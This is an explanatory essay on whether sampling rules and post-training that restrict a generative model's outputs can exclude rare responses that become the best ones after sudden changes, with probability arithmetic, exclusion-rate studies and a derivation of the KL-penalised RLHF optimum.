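# How restricting a generative model's outputs can exclude the best response when conditions change

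## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns in a large body of text, images or other data and then produces new material of the same sort. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. Developers rarely release a model straight after its first training. They train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, adjust how it picks its words, and often put filters around it. These steps make some outputs less likely or impossible, which developers want in ordinary use, for example to keep a customer-service chatbot from insulting even one customer in a thousand.

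Restricting a generative model's outputs can cause a problem that does not appear in ordinary use. After a pandemic, a market crash or a sudden change in the law, the best response to a request may be one that used to be rare for good reason. If the restrictions exclude that response, the model cannot give it. How much this matters depends partly on how real models behave and partly on simple probability.

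### How a model arrives at an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeating that step produces a whole answer. To make each prediction, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) sets out the formula, in which a token with score z gets the probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

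Because an exponential is never zero, this procedure gives every token some probability, however poorly it fits. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 200 tokens, each 95% likely given the text before it, has a probability of about 1 in 28,500. Almost any exact wording of a long answer is therefore rare. That kind of rarity is harmless, because what matters is p, the combined probability of all the wordings that would do the job.

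A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible outputs for a given input. Developers can alter its outputs by changing the model itself. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it tends to continue a text when a user might want an answer. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied the name and went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

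They can also leave the model alone and change how the system draws from it, for instance by adjusting the temperature, a number by which the system divides all the scores before applying the softmax. Suppose one of two possible tokens is 99 times as likely as the other. At a temperature of 1, the less likely token comes up about once in 100 draws. At 0.5, the ratio becomes 9,801 to 1, and that token comes up about once in 9,800 draws.

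### Stillman's claim

Stillman (2024), in *When a Black Box meets a Black Swan*, argues that such measures can backfire. The black box is the generative model, whose behaviour nobody can work out from written rules, and a black swan is Nassim Taleb's name for an extreme and rare event. Stillman describes a "sampling space" that contains all the probabilities from which a model's outputs are drawn. Prompt design, temperature and post-training shift or shrink this space until it meets some criterion, such as fewer factual errors or less offensive language. The term is most useful in a slightly stricter sense, as the set of outputs a deployed system can produce, with their probabilities, after all training and generation settings have taken effect.

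Stillman thinks developers who shape a model's outputs assume that users' requirements will stay roughly the same, at least until the next release. Stillman considers this reasonable most of the time. What is extremely offensive today will still offend most users in a few months, and the maker of an image generator for baroque architecture can expect the style to stay the same. But upheavals sometimes come much faster than software releases, and Stillman's examples are Pompeii, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Before the pandemic, many European governments apparently believed that a national lockdown was impossible, but they then imposed lockdowns and most people complied. Stillman argues that when operating conditions change, constraints that worked well in normal times "could make optimal but low probability sequences inaccessible".

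Beyond that sentence, the essay contains little about lost outputs. Stillman's larger worry is that many systems will respond to the shock in the same way. In a financial crash, trading strategies that rely on similarly constrained models might all recommend moving into the same safe stock, and the herd would move faster than one that included human decision-makers. On Stillman's account, similar constraints are enough to cause this even if the systems have different models and architectures, and regulation might make the constraints more similar still. The essay is a thought experiment without measurements. Stillman and Baggott (2024) later ran a toy market with AI traders in *Neuro-Symbolic Traders* and found lower prices than in the historical data.

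The claim as a whole needs four things to be true, and any of them could be false:

1. The restriction removes rare outputs that the model could otherwise have produced.
2. Some of those outputs are the best ones under changed conditions, meaning a situation in which the best outputs differ from those that were best when developers trained and tuned the system.
3. The system, or the people who run it, cannot get those outputs back in time.
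4. Other systems have the same gap, so that they fail together.

AI systems can lose useful outputs without behaving alike, and they can behave alike without losing any. A hospital that relies on one badly restricted system can be harmed even if every other hospital's system behaves differently. If a thousand funds each receive sound advice to buy the same stock, the crowding may spoil advice that would have been good for any one of them, even though no system has lost any outputs. Evidence that AI systems behave alike therefore does little to establish that restrictions exclude good answers.

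Stillman also moves rather quickly from events that are rare in the world to outputs that are rare for a model. A national lockdown was an unlikely event in 2019, but a model told that a deadly virus was spreading and the hospitals were full would not necessarily give a low probability to recommending one. The output distribution depends on the input, so a prompt that describes the new situation may make the formerly rare response the most likely one, even with every restriction still in place. The claim holds only if the response stays rare when the input describes the change, or if the model never receives that description. A flat ban on an output meets this condition because it applies to every prompt. It is much less clear whether temperature or preference training does, and only experiments can settle that.

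### Three ways for an output to be missing

"Inaccessible" covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs whose probability is above zero. In *The Invisible Leash?*, a study of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that an unmasked softmax gives positive probability to every finite completion that the generation rules permit. Probabilities of exactly zero therefore come from those rules. Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before each draw, and a list of forbidden words has the same effect. If a token's probability is zero at some point in an answer, no amount of sampling will produce any answer that uses the token there. The model still has its original probabilities, though, and anyone with access to the setting can quickly restore them.

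An output may also remain in the support but be too improbable to be useful. It is reachable if it is likely enough to appear within the number of samples a system will actually draw. Wu and colleagues make this precise by adding up the probability of all correct responses to each question, after temperature and truncation are applied, and counting the question as accessible only if the total exceeds a small threshold. Reachability therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the model. A laboratory that draws 10,000 samples can reach answers that a chatbot drawing one is unlikely to produce.

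*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure: how often a reference distribution produces a response to which the model gives at most 1/N of the reference's probability. The paper proves that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, to succeed. Suppose an expert who understands the new situation would give a certain piece of advice in 20% of cases, and the model gives it once in 50,000. The expert is 10,000 times more likely to give that advice, and a hundred samples from the model are very unlikely to include it.

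Finally, the model may never have learned the output. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that only estimates how often each of two responses occurs. If the rare response makes up 1 case in 10,000 and the training data holds 5,000 examples, there is about a 61% chance that the rare response never appears in the data. The best fit then gives it a probability of zero. Chen and colleagues call this "missing mass". A real language model has a softmax and generalises from one text to another, so it would give the response some tiny probability, but that probability would not be based on knowledge of the response. The name of a drug that chemists first made after the training data ended is an example of such a response. Lifting every restriction would not help, because the system needs new information, through further training or the prompt.

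A gap of this last sort existed before anyone restricted the model, so it is not evidence for Stillman's claim. A fair test has to compare the restricted system with the same model before the restriction. Sampling alone cannot always distinguish ignorance from a very low probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if an output's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always fail to include it, whether its probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

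In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the eight models of the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set from programming contests, and none of the models solved any of them. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. That is plausible, but a success rate of one in a million on each problem would have produced much the same result.

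### How many samples a rare output takes

If one sample is good with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is good is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k samples pass@k. If each sample has a small probability p of success, reaching a pass@k of 95% takes about 3/p samples. That is about 30,000 samples when p is 1/10,000 and about 3 million when p is 1/1,000,000. If p is zero, pass@k is zero for every k, so no number of samples is enough.

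A restriction can remove an output in practice without reducing its probability to zero. If post-training lowers p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the number of samples needed for a good chance of seeing the output rises from about 300 to about 30,000, and a system that answers each request once will almost never produce it. Small probabilities can still be useful to someone who is willing to draw many samples. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of the programming-contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of mathematics problems, an even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57%.

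Researchers do not know p in advance and have to estimate it from samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The better method is to draw more than k samples, count the successes, and compute the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain at least one success. With 10 samples and 1 success, this gives a pass@5 of 50%, where the naive calculation gives 41%. Reports that a model "cannot" produce something usually rest on samples with no successes, which only set an upper limit on p. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 independent samples are consistent with a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

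The formula also assumes that p is the same for every sample. This is close to the truth for repeated draws on one fixed prompt, but not across many prompts, because some are much harder than others. Using the average success rate then overestimates the chance of success. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives only an upper bound when p is replaced by an average success rate. The bound can be loose. Suppose the success rate is zero in half of all crisis situations and 1 in 5,000 in the other half. The average is 1 in 10,000, for which the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 30,000 samples. The true figure is just under 50%, and it can never rise above 50% because the system fails in half the situations however many samples it draws. Even if no success rate is zero, the hardest cases eventually account for most of the failures. The failure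 rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, which is the subject of *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A system with a good average success rate may still never find the answer in a few situations, and those that follow a sudden change could well be among them.

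Once a model has produced a good response, a verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, must also recognise it among the other samples. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, a set of mathematics problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 samples, this rose to 98.44%. But when majority voting or a learned scoring model picked the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain the plateau for voting. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it.

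Voting does not solve Stillman's problem, because a rare response cannot win a vote. A system that samples widely and then votes will discard the rare responses that wide sampling was meant to recover. It needs a verifier that judges responses by the new conditions instead of the old ones.

The same arithmetic explains why developers restrict models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a dangerous output has a one-in-a-million probability on every query, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from small tests. When they used samples of 900 queries to predict the risk of the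 worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

A rare harmful output does damage if it reaches any user, while a rare helpful output has to reach the particular person who needs it, when they need it. If the helpful output appears once in a million samples, a person who draws 100 samples has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A developer who looks only at this comparison has good reason to prevent the model from producing rare outputs.

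### When the restriction pays

Whether excluding an output helps depends on how often conditions change and how valuable that output would have been. In an example with invented values, a system chooses between two actions. Action A is worth 10 in normal conditions and −100 after a change. Action B is worth 0 in normal conditions and 50 after a change. An unrestricted system picks B 5% of the time, whatever the conditions, and a restricted system never picks it. The share of all decisions made under changed conditions is q.

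The restricted system scores 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q on average. The unrestricted system scores 9.5 per decision in normal conditions and −92.5 after a change, for an average of 9.5 − 102q. The two averages are equal at q = 1/16, so restricting gives the higher average unless changed conditions make up more than 1 in 16 decisions. A developer who expects them in 1 decision out of 100 does better on average by restricting, even though B beats A by 150 points after a change.

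When q is above 1 in 16, the unrestricted system outperforms the restricted one, but a system that always chose B would do better than both. Picking B at random is never the best policy, because it earns slightly less in normal times and still chooses the disastrous action 95% of the time in a crisis. Keeping B available is useful because something can select it when it is needed. A system that keeps B, recognises the change and switches earns 10(1 − q) + 50q, or 10 + 40q, which is more than either the restricted or the unrestricted system earns at every q above zero.

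| Share of decisions under changed conditions | Restricted: always A | Unrestricted: B 5% of the time | Keeps B and recognises the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9 | 8.48 | 10.4 |
| 1 in 16 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10 | −1 | −0.7 | 14 |

Perfect recognition is hard to achieve, so suppose instead that the system switches to B in a share h of the decisions after a change, and by mistake in a share f of the normal ones. Compared with the restricted system, it gains 150 points for each correct switch and loses 10 for each false alarm, so it scores higher overall when 150hq is larger than 10f(1 − q). If changed conditions make up 1 decision in 100 (q = 0.01), h must be at least 6.6 times f. A system that catches only half of the changes then still scores higher with false alarms in up to about 7.5% of normal decisions, which seems achievable. If changed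 conditions make up 1 decision in 1,000, the limit for the same system falls to about 0.75%. The unrestricted system is equivalent to a detector that cannot distinguish changed conditions from normal ones, with h and f both at 5%, so it scores lower than the restricted system when changes are rare.

The threshold of 1 in 16 is only as reliable as the numbers behind it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of q for black swans. An average can also mislead. If −100 means bankruptcy, the firm can't earn 10 points on later normal days, so keeping B may be worthwhile at a much lower q. The harm B does in normal conditions is also uncertain. The example values B at 0 in those conditions, which means it only wastes an opportunity. If the value were −1,000, as for an output that helps someone make a weapon, the restriction would give better results on average unless changed conditions made up more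 than about 87% of all decisions.

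## Cutting off unlikely tokens during generation

Rules for choosing each token are the easiest restriction to study because they leave the model unchanged. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can work out exactly which tokens a rule removes.

### The rules

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "To slow the outbreak, the government should close the". It gives "schools" a probability of 50%, "borders" 25%, "bars" 12%, "airports" 8% and "factories" 5%. These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, but five are enough to show what each rule does.

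Aboulalaâ shows in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that setting the temperature to T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares the probabilities, which lifts "schools" to about 74% and cuts "factories" from 5% to about 0.7%. At a temperature of 2, "factories" rises to about 11%. No word's probability falls to zero, but the reductions at low temperatures multiply over a long answer. If a good answer needs a 5% token at three points and is otherwise certain, its probability is 1 in 8,000 at a temperature of 1 and, with the same alternatives at each point, about 1 in 2.4 million at 0.5.

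Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. With k = 3, it removes "airports" and "factories". Its weakness is that k stays the same for every sentence. Aboulalaâ points out that after "The capital of France is", it keeps k − 1 poor candidates, while after "The story begins with", it may discard many good ones.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first three words add up to only 87%, so the rule also keeps "airports" and removes only "factories". At this setting, the rule always keeps a token with a probability above 10%, because all the other tokens together add up to less than 90%.

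Min-p sampling removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's probability (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025, *p-less Sampling*). With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold in the example is 10%, so min-p removes "airports" and "factories".

Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability is below a fixed floor, epsilon. Typical floors are between 0.0003 and 0.0009, so all five words remain. Eta sampling lowers the floor when the model's probability is spread over many tokens. Its floor is the smaller of epsilon and a constant times e^(−H), where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy, a measure of that spread.

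Locally typical sampling also uses entropy, but it can remove the most likely word. It keeps the tokens whose surprise, −ln p, is closest to the entropy of the whole distribution, adding tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. In the example, the entropy is 1.30, and the surprise is 1.39 for "borders", 0.69 for "schools" and 3.00 for "factories". With a total of 0.2, the rule keeps only "borders" and removes "schools", the most likely word. With a total of 0.9, it keeps the same four words as top-p.

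| Setting | schools | borders | bars | airports | factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 25% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 74.4% | 18.6% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 2 | 34.3% | 24.3% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 57.5% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 26.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 57.5% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 0 | 0 |
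| Epsilon, floor 0.0009 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Locally typical, total 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers often combine these rules, and by convention they apply the temperature first, so it affects which words the truncation removes. In the example, top-p at 0.9 keeps four words at a temperature of 1, only "schools" and "borders" at 0.5, and all five at 2. A low temperature alone removes no words, but a temperature of 0.5 combined with top-p makes three of the five impossible.

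### Why developers cut off the tail

Truncation is necessary because a model's smallest probabilities are unreliable. If all its probabilities were exactly right, sampling at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the word choices of human text, including the rare ones. The errors come partly from training. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The penalty is 13.8 for a token that occurs after the model gave it one chance in a million, but moving 3% of the probability onto thousands of useless tokens adds only about 0.03 to the penalty for each of the others. Training therefore does little to stop a model from spreading some probability over tokens that make no sense.

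That small share becomes a serious problem in a long text. Aboulalaâ assumes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step and that an answer has 500 tokens. The answer would then contain 15 implausible tokens on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 4 million. A single bad token can also ruin the rest of the answer.

Always taking the most probable continuation doesn't work either. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 using beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Asked to continue an article about an army officer, the model made him commander of a regiment's 1st battalion, then of its 2nd, then of its 3rd. On a five-point scale, people rated beam-search texts 2.00 on average and human texts 3.26.

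Holtzman and colleagues described this kind of degeneration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) and introduced top-p sampling to keep some randomness without sampling from the unreliable tail. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), Hewitt, Manning and Liang treated the stray probability as a kind of smoothing over the true distribution, which truncation tries to undo to recover the tokens that really are possible. They thought the existing rules did this too crudely, so they proposed epsilon and eta sampling.

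### How often truncation removes a human writer's word

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often these rules would have stopped a model from writing what a person wrote. They used 5,261 English texts: 1,947 passages of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports. At each position in a text, five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B, computed probabilities for the next token given the human text so far. The researchers then checked whether a given rule would have kept the token the writer chose. The exclusion rate is the share of human tokens that the rule would have removed.

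The average exclusion rate was about 18% with top-k at 10, and about 8% with either top-k at 50 or top-p at 0.9. Always taking the most probable token would have excluded 49.5%. Human writers usually chose one of the model's top few candidates, with a median rank between 1 and 2. But the mean rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text, because a minority of their choices ranked very far down the list.

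A second analysis compared more rules on the same texts and gave slightly higher rates for some of the standard ones.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, floor 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Epsilon, floor 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, epsilon 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |
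| Locally typical, total 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 |
| Locally typical, total 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 |

The probability floors, epsilon and eta, did best. In all five models, each had a setting that excluded fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping fewer tokens on average. For example, if one token has a probability of 92% and eight others have 1% each, top-p at 0.9 keeps only the first, while a floor of 0.0009 keeps all nine. If 200 tokens are about equally likely, top-k at 50 removes three quarters of them and the same floor removes none. Developers could therefore recover a fair number of good words by switching to a floor, without keeping more tokens on average.

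Across all the truncation rules, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed. Top-p at 0.9, for example, removed about 8% of the probability and excluded 8.8% of the human tokens. This is roughly what we would expect from a model with accurate probabilities, since words given a total of 8% of the probability should appear about 8% of the time. The result suggests that the tail contains real human choices as well as noise, but not that truncation is especially likely to remove good words.

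Truncation excludes tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, more often than those in function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate analysis of 600 texts using three smaller GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k at 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. At 50, the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and predicts text much less well than newer models, so the absolute numbers are probably too high for current systems. The gap is still important for Stillman's claim because an unusual recommendation depends on its content words, such as the noun that distinguishes "close the factories" from "close the schools".

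Only one of the published examples comes close to a test of changed conditions. It is a Wikinews report on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, which happened after all the models' training data ended. Top-k at 10 excluded 24.6% of the report's tokens for GPT2-XL and 14.8% for Qwen2-7B, compared with an average of 15.7% for news reports across the five models. The report on an event that few people expected therefore had a fairly ordinary exclusion rate, at least in Qwen2-7B. But one passage can't support a general conclusion, and the report describes an event, whereas Stillman is concerned with advice on how to respond to one.

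### From excluded tokens to excluded answers

A small exclusion rate per token could add up to a large one per passage. If every token independently had a 92% chance of surviving, a 20-token passage would have a 0.92^20, or about 19%, chance of keeping all its tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against this calculation because exclusions can depend on one another. The share of passages that survive could be anywhere from 92%, if all the excluded tokens fall in the same 8% of passages, to zero, if every passage contains at least one.

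Even a reliable figure for how many passages truncation excludes would overstate how much advice is lost, because a model that can't write "shut the factories" may still write "halt industrial production". Truncation removes a piece of advice only if every adequate wording of it includes a token that the rule cuts.

Stillman wrote about low-probability sequences, but truncation acts on single tokens, and a rare answer can consist entirely of likely tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 40% each make an answer with a probability of about 1 in 9,500. Top-p at 0.9 keeps all ten, and rescaling may make the answer slightly more likely. Another answer might be equally rare because one of its tokens has a probability of 1 in 9,500 and the rest are certain. Top-p would normally make that answer impossible. Truncation is therefore fairly unlikely to exclude an unusual plan that the model can reach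 through a series of plausible steps, but much more likely to exclude one that depends on a single very unlikely word, unless the prompt makes that word more likely.

Garcés Arias and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the excluded tokens or of the text that the probability floors produce. A human writer's choice may be an arbitrary synonym, a name that nobody could have predicted or a mistake, so it is not necessarily the best one. The study's texts are also ordinary fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. The exclusion rate shows that truncation removes words people use, which supports the first part of Stillman's claim for these rules. It provides little evidence for the second part, that some of those words are the best ones after a change.

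Garcés Arias and colleagues set out to explain why software can recognise machine-written text. They trained a classifier on texts from GPT2-XL, using only measures of predictability and word variety, and tested it on texts from five newer models. It scored 0.949 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on each newer model separately scored almost the same. Sampling rules may therefore leave similar traces in quite different models, as one would expect from Stillman's argument about shared constraints. There are other possible explanations, such as the tendency of many models to produce repetitive text.

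### Exploring where the model is unsure

A flat distribution can mean that many continuations are good or that the model can't reliably pick out the right one. Keeping more options makes sense at the start of a story, but in the middle of a calculation it may only let in more errors. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning tasks mostly involve the second kind of uncertainty, so developers should sample less where the model's confidence is low.

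In their main experiment, Li and colleagues controlled which steps involved random sampling. The system took the most probable token at every step unless that token's probability fell within a chosen range, in which case it sampled from the full distribution. They drew many answers to each problem this way and took a majority vote. Sampling only at the least confident steps did not improve accuracy and produced few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling at steps where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Answers with more low-probability tokens were also less accurate.

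Li and colleagues used these findings to design rules that cut tokens by their estimated correctness. They ran the model through solved problems and recorded how often its first, second and lower-ranked candidates matched the next token of the reference solution, at each level of confidence. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave its top candidate a probability above 0.8, that candidate matched 90.7% of the time and the second matched 3.9%. Calibrated-TopK keeps candidates down to the lowest rank that was correct at least 5% of the time. Calibrated-ε fits a curve that converts any probability into an estimated correctness and applies the same 5% threshold. A cruder rule, Greedy-Threshold, takes the top token whenever that token's probability is below 0.3.

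On school mathematics problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 38.6% with unrestricted sampling and a vote over 32 answers. Top-p raised the score to 43.6%, and both calibrated rules raised it to 47.1%. On varied reasoning problems, Calibrated-ε raised the score from 16.2% without restrictions to 32.0%. These large gains from removing tokens count against the view that unlikely tokens are a useful source of good ideas.

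The same results give weaker support to the advice to stop exploring at unsure steps. Greedy-Threshold, which does only that, reached 40.6% on the mathematics problems, while plain epsilon sampling with an unusually high floor of 0.05 reached 46.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing unlikely tokens at every step.

The experiments also measure something different from what matters after a shock. Rare answers can't win a vote, so the scores may miss the benefit of rare tokens. The correctness table counts any departure from the reference wording as an error, even if it leads to the right result. The table also comes from past problems, so a rule calibrated on it reflects how often lower-ranked candidates used to be right. After conditions change, they may be right more often, which would make the unchanged rule too strict.

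A model that faces a situation unlike its training data will probably be unsure because it lacks knowledge, and sampling more widely from such a model mostly produces more wrong answers. Keeping unlikely tokens would therefore mainly help systems that sample repeatedly and check the answers with a verifier.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) to produce creative but coherent text. Its threshold rises and falls with the model's confidence. In tests by Li and colleagues, min-p did better than top-p (46.6% against 43.6% on the mathematics problems) but no better than the high epsilon floor.

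Critics say min-p depends too much on its settings. Tan and colleagues accept that it handles high temperatures better than older rules, but find it sensitive to the chosen fraction. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, report that the accuracy of both top-p and min-p falls as the temperature rises, and is close to zero at a temperature of 10. Min-p loses accuracy because a cutoff applied after the temperature loosens as the temperature rises. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps any token whose original probability is at least 0.1^T times that of the top token, where T is the temperature. This threshold is a tenth at a temperature of 1, a hundredth at 2 and one ten-billionth at 10, which lets in almost any token.

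Few people would run a system at a temperature of 10, and applying the truncation before the temperature would avoid the problem. Both groups of critics are also promoting their own rules. Tan and colleagues set the threshold at the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.336 in the outbreak example, so only "schools" survives. Ding and colleagues cut at the steepest drop in the model's scores, giving more weight to drops near the top, and this also leaves only "schools". Rules this strict can work well at high temperatures because they leave few tokens for the temperature to reweight. They may well do better than min-p on arithmetic, but they exclude far more in this example.

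### Who still controls the settings

Changing a setting is enough to restore a truncated token, but leading closed models no longer reliably offer that setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that Amazon's cloud service allows only a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both, and no top-k. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, developers could still set either temperature or top-p. By Claude Opus 4.7, all three settings were gone, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

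Google has deprecated the same three settings for its Gemini 3 models, saying that the model manages its own sampling, and tells developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove them. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had already warned that temperatures below 1.0 could cause looping or worse reasoning. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, developers reported that GPT-5 rejected the temperature setting.

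A bank or hospital that uses one of these models can't loosen the sampling itself in a crisis, so it depends on the provider. But it also can't tighten the sampling in normal times and then forget about it, which was one way Stillman expected deployers to narrow their systems. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent outputs write explicit rules into the system's instructions instead, so some of the narrowing may move there.

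The fixed settings may also be loose. A top-p of 0.99 at a temperature of 1.0 truncates almost nothing. In the five open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, top-p at 0.99 excluded only 0.8% of human tokens. Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but customers who can't change the settings can't easily check which rule applies or how strict it is.

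People who run open-weight models on their own computers still control these settings, though they can inherit restrictions without noticing. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that a software library's default settings can add truncation the user never asked for. Removing every truncation rule restores the model's full output distribution, but raising the temperature can't undo narrowing caused by training, because it makes useless tokens more likely along with useful ones.

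## Training on demonstrations and human preferences

Unlike truncation, post-training changes the model's own probabilities, so a developer who wants the old output distribution back has to reload an earlier version of the model or train it again. Most assistants first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then through training on people's choices between answers. These steps make the assistant far more useful, but they also tend to cause narrowing, the concentration of a model's probability on fewer distinct outputs.

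### How example answers move probability

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model a prompt with a good answer and adjust the model to make that answer more likely. The penalty is the same as in the model's first training, −ln p for each token of the example. Training reduces this penalty by raising the score of the example's token and lowering every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the example continues the sentence about the outbreak with "schools", to which the model assigns a probability of 50%. For every 0.5 points that a small step adds to the score of "schools", it subtracts 0.25 from "borders" and 0.05 from "factories". The example doesn't show whether closing factories would be a good response, and "factories" becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

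As a model trains on many examples, the frequencies of its answers approach those in the examples. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as reducing the divergence between the training set's distribution and the model's. If one example in twenty recommends closing factories, a model that fits the data well will give that answer about 5% of the time. If every example recommends closing schools, it will give that answer close to 100% of the time. How much fine-tuning narrows a model therefore depends heavily on how varied the examples are.

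### How preferences move probability

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts these choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer y′ is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of y minus the reward of y′. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly, and if the reward of y is about 1.39 higher, 80% prefer y. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

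Korbak and colleagues point out that if reward were the only goal, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If π(y) is the new probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference probability, the training tries to maximise

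Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. With this expression in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β).

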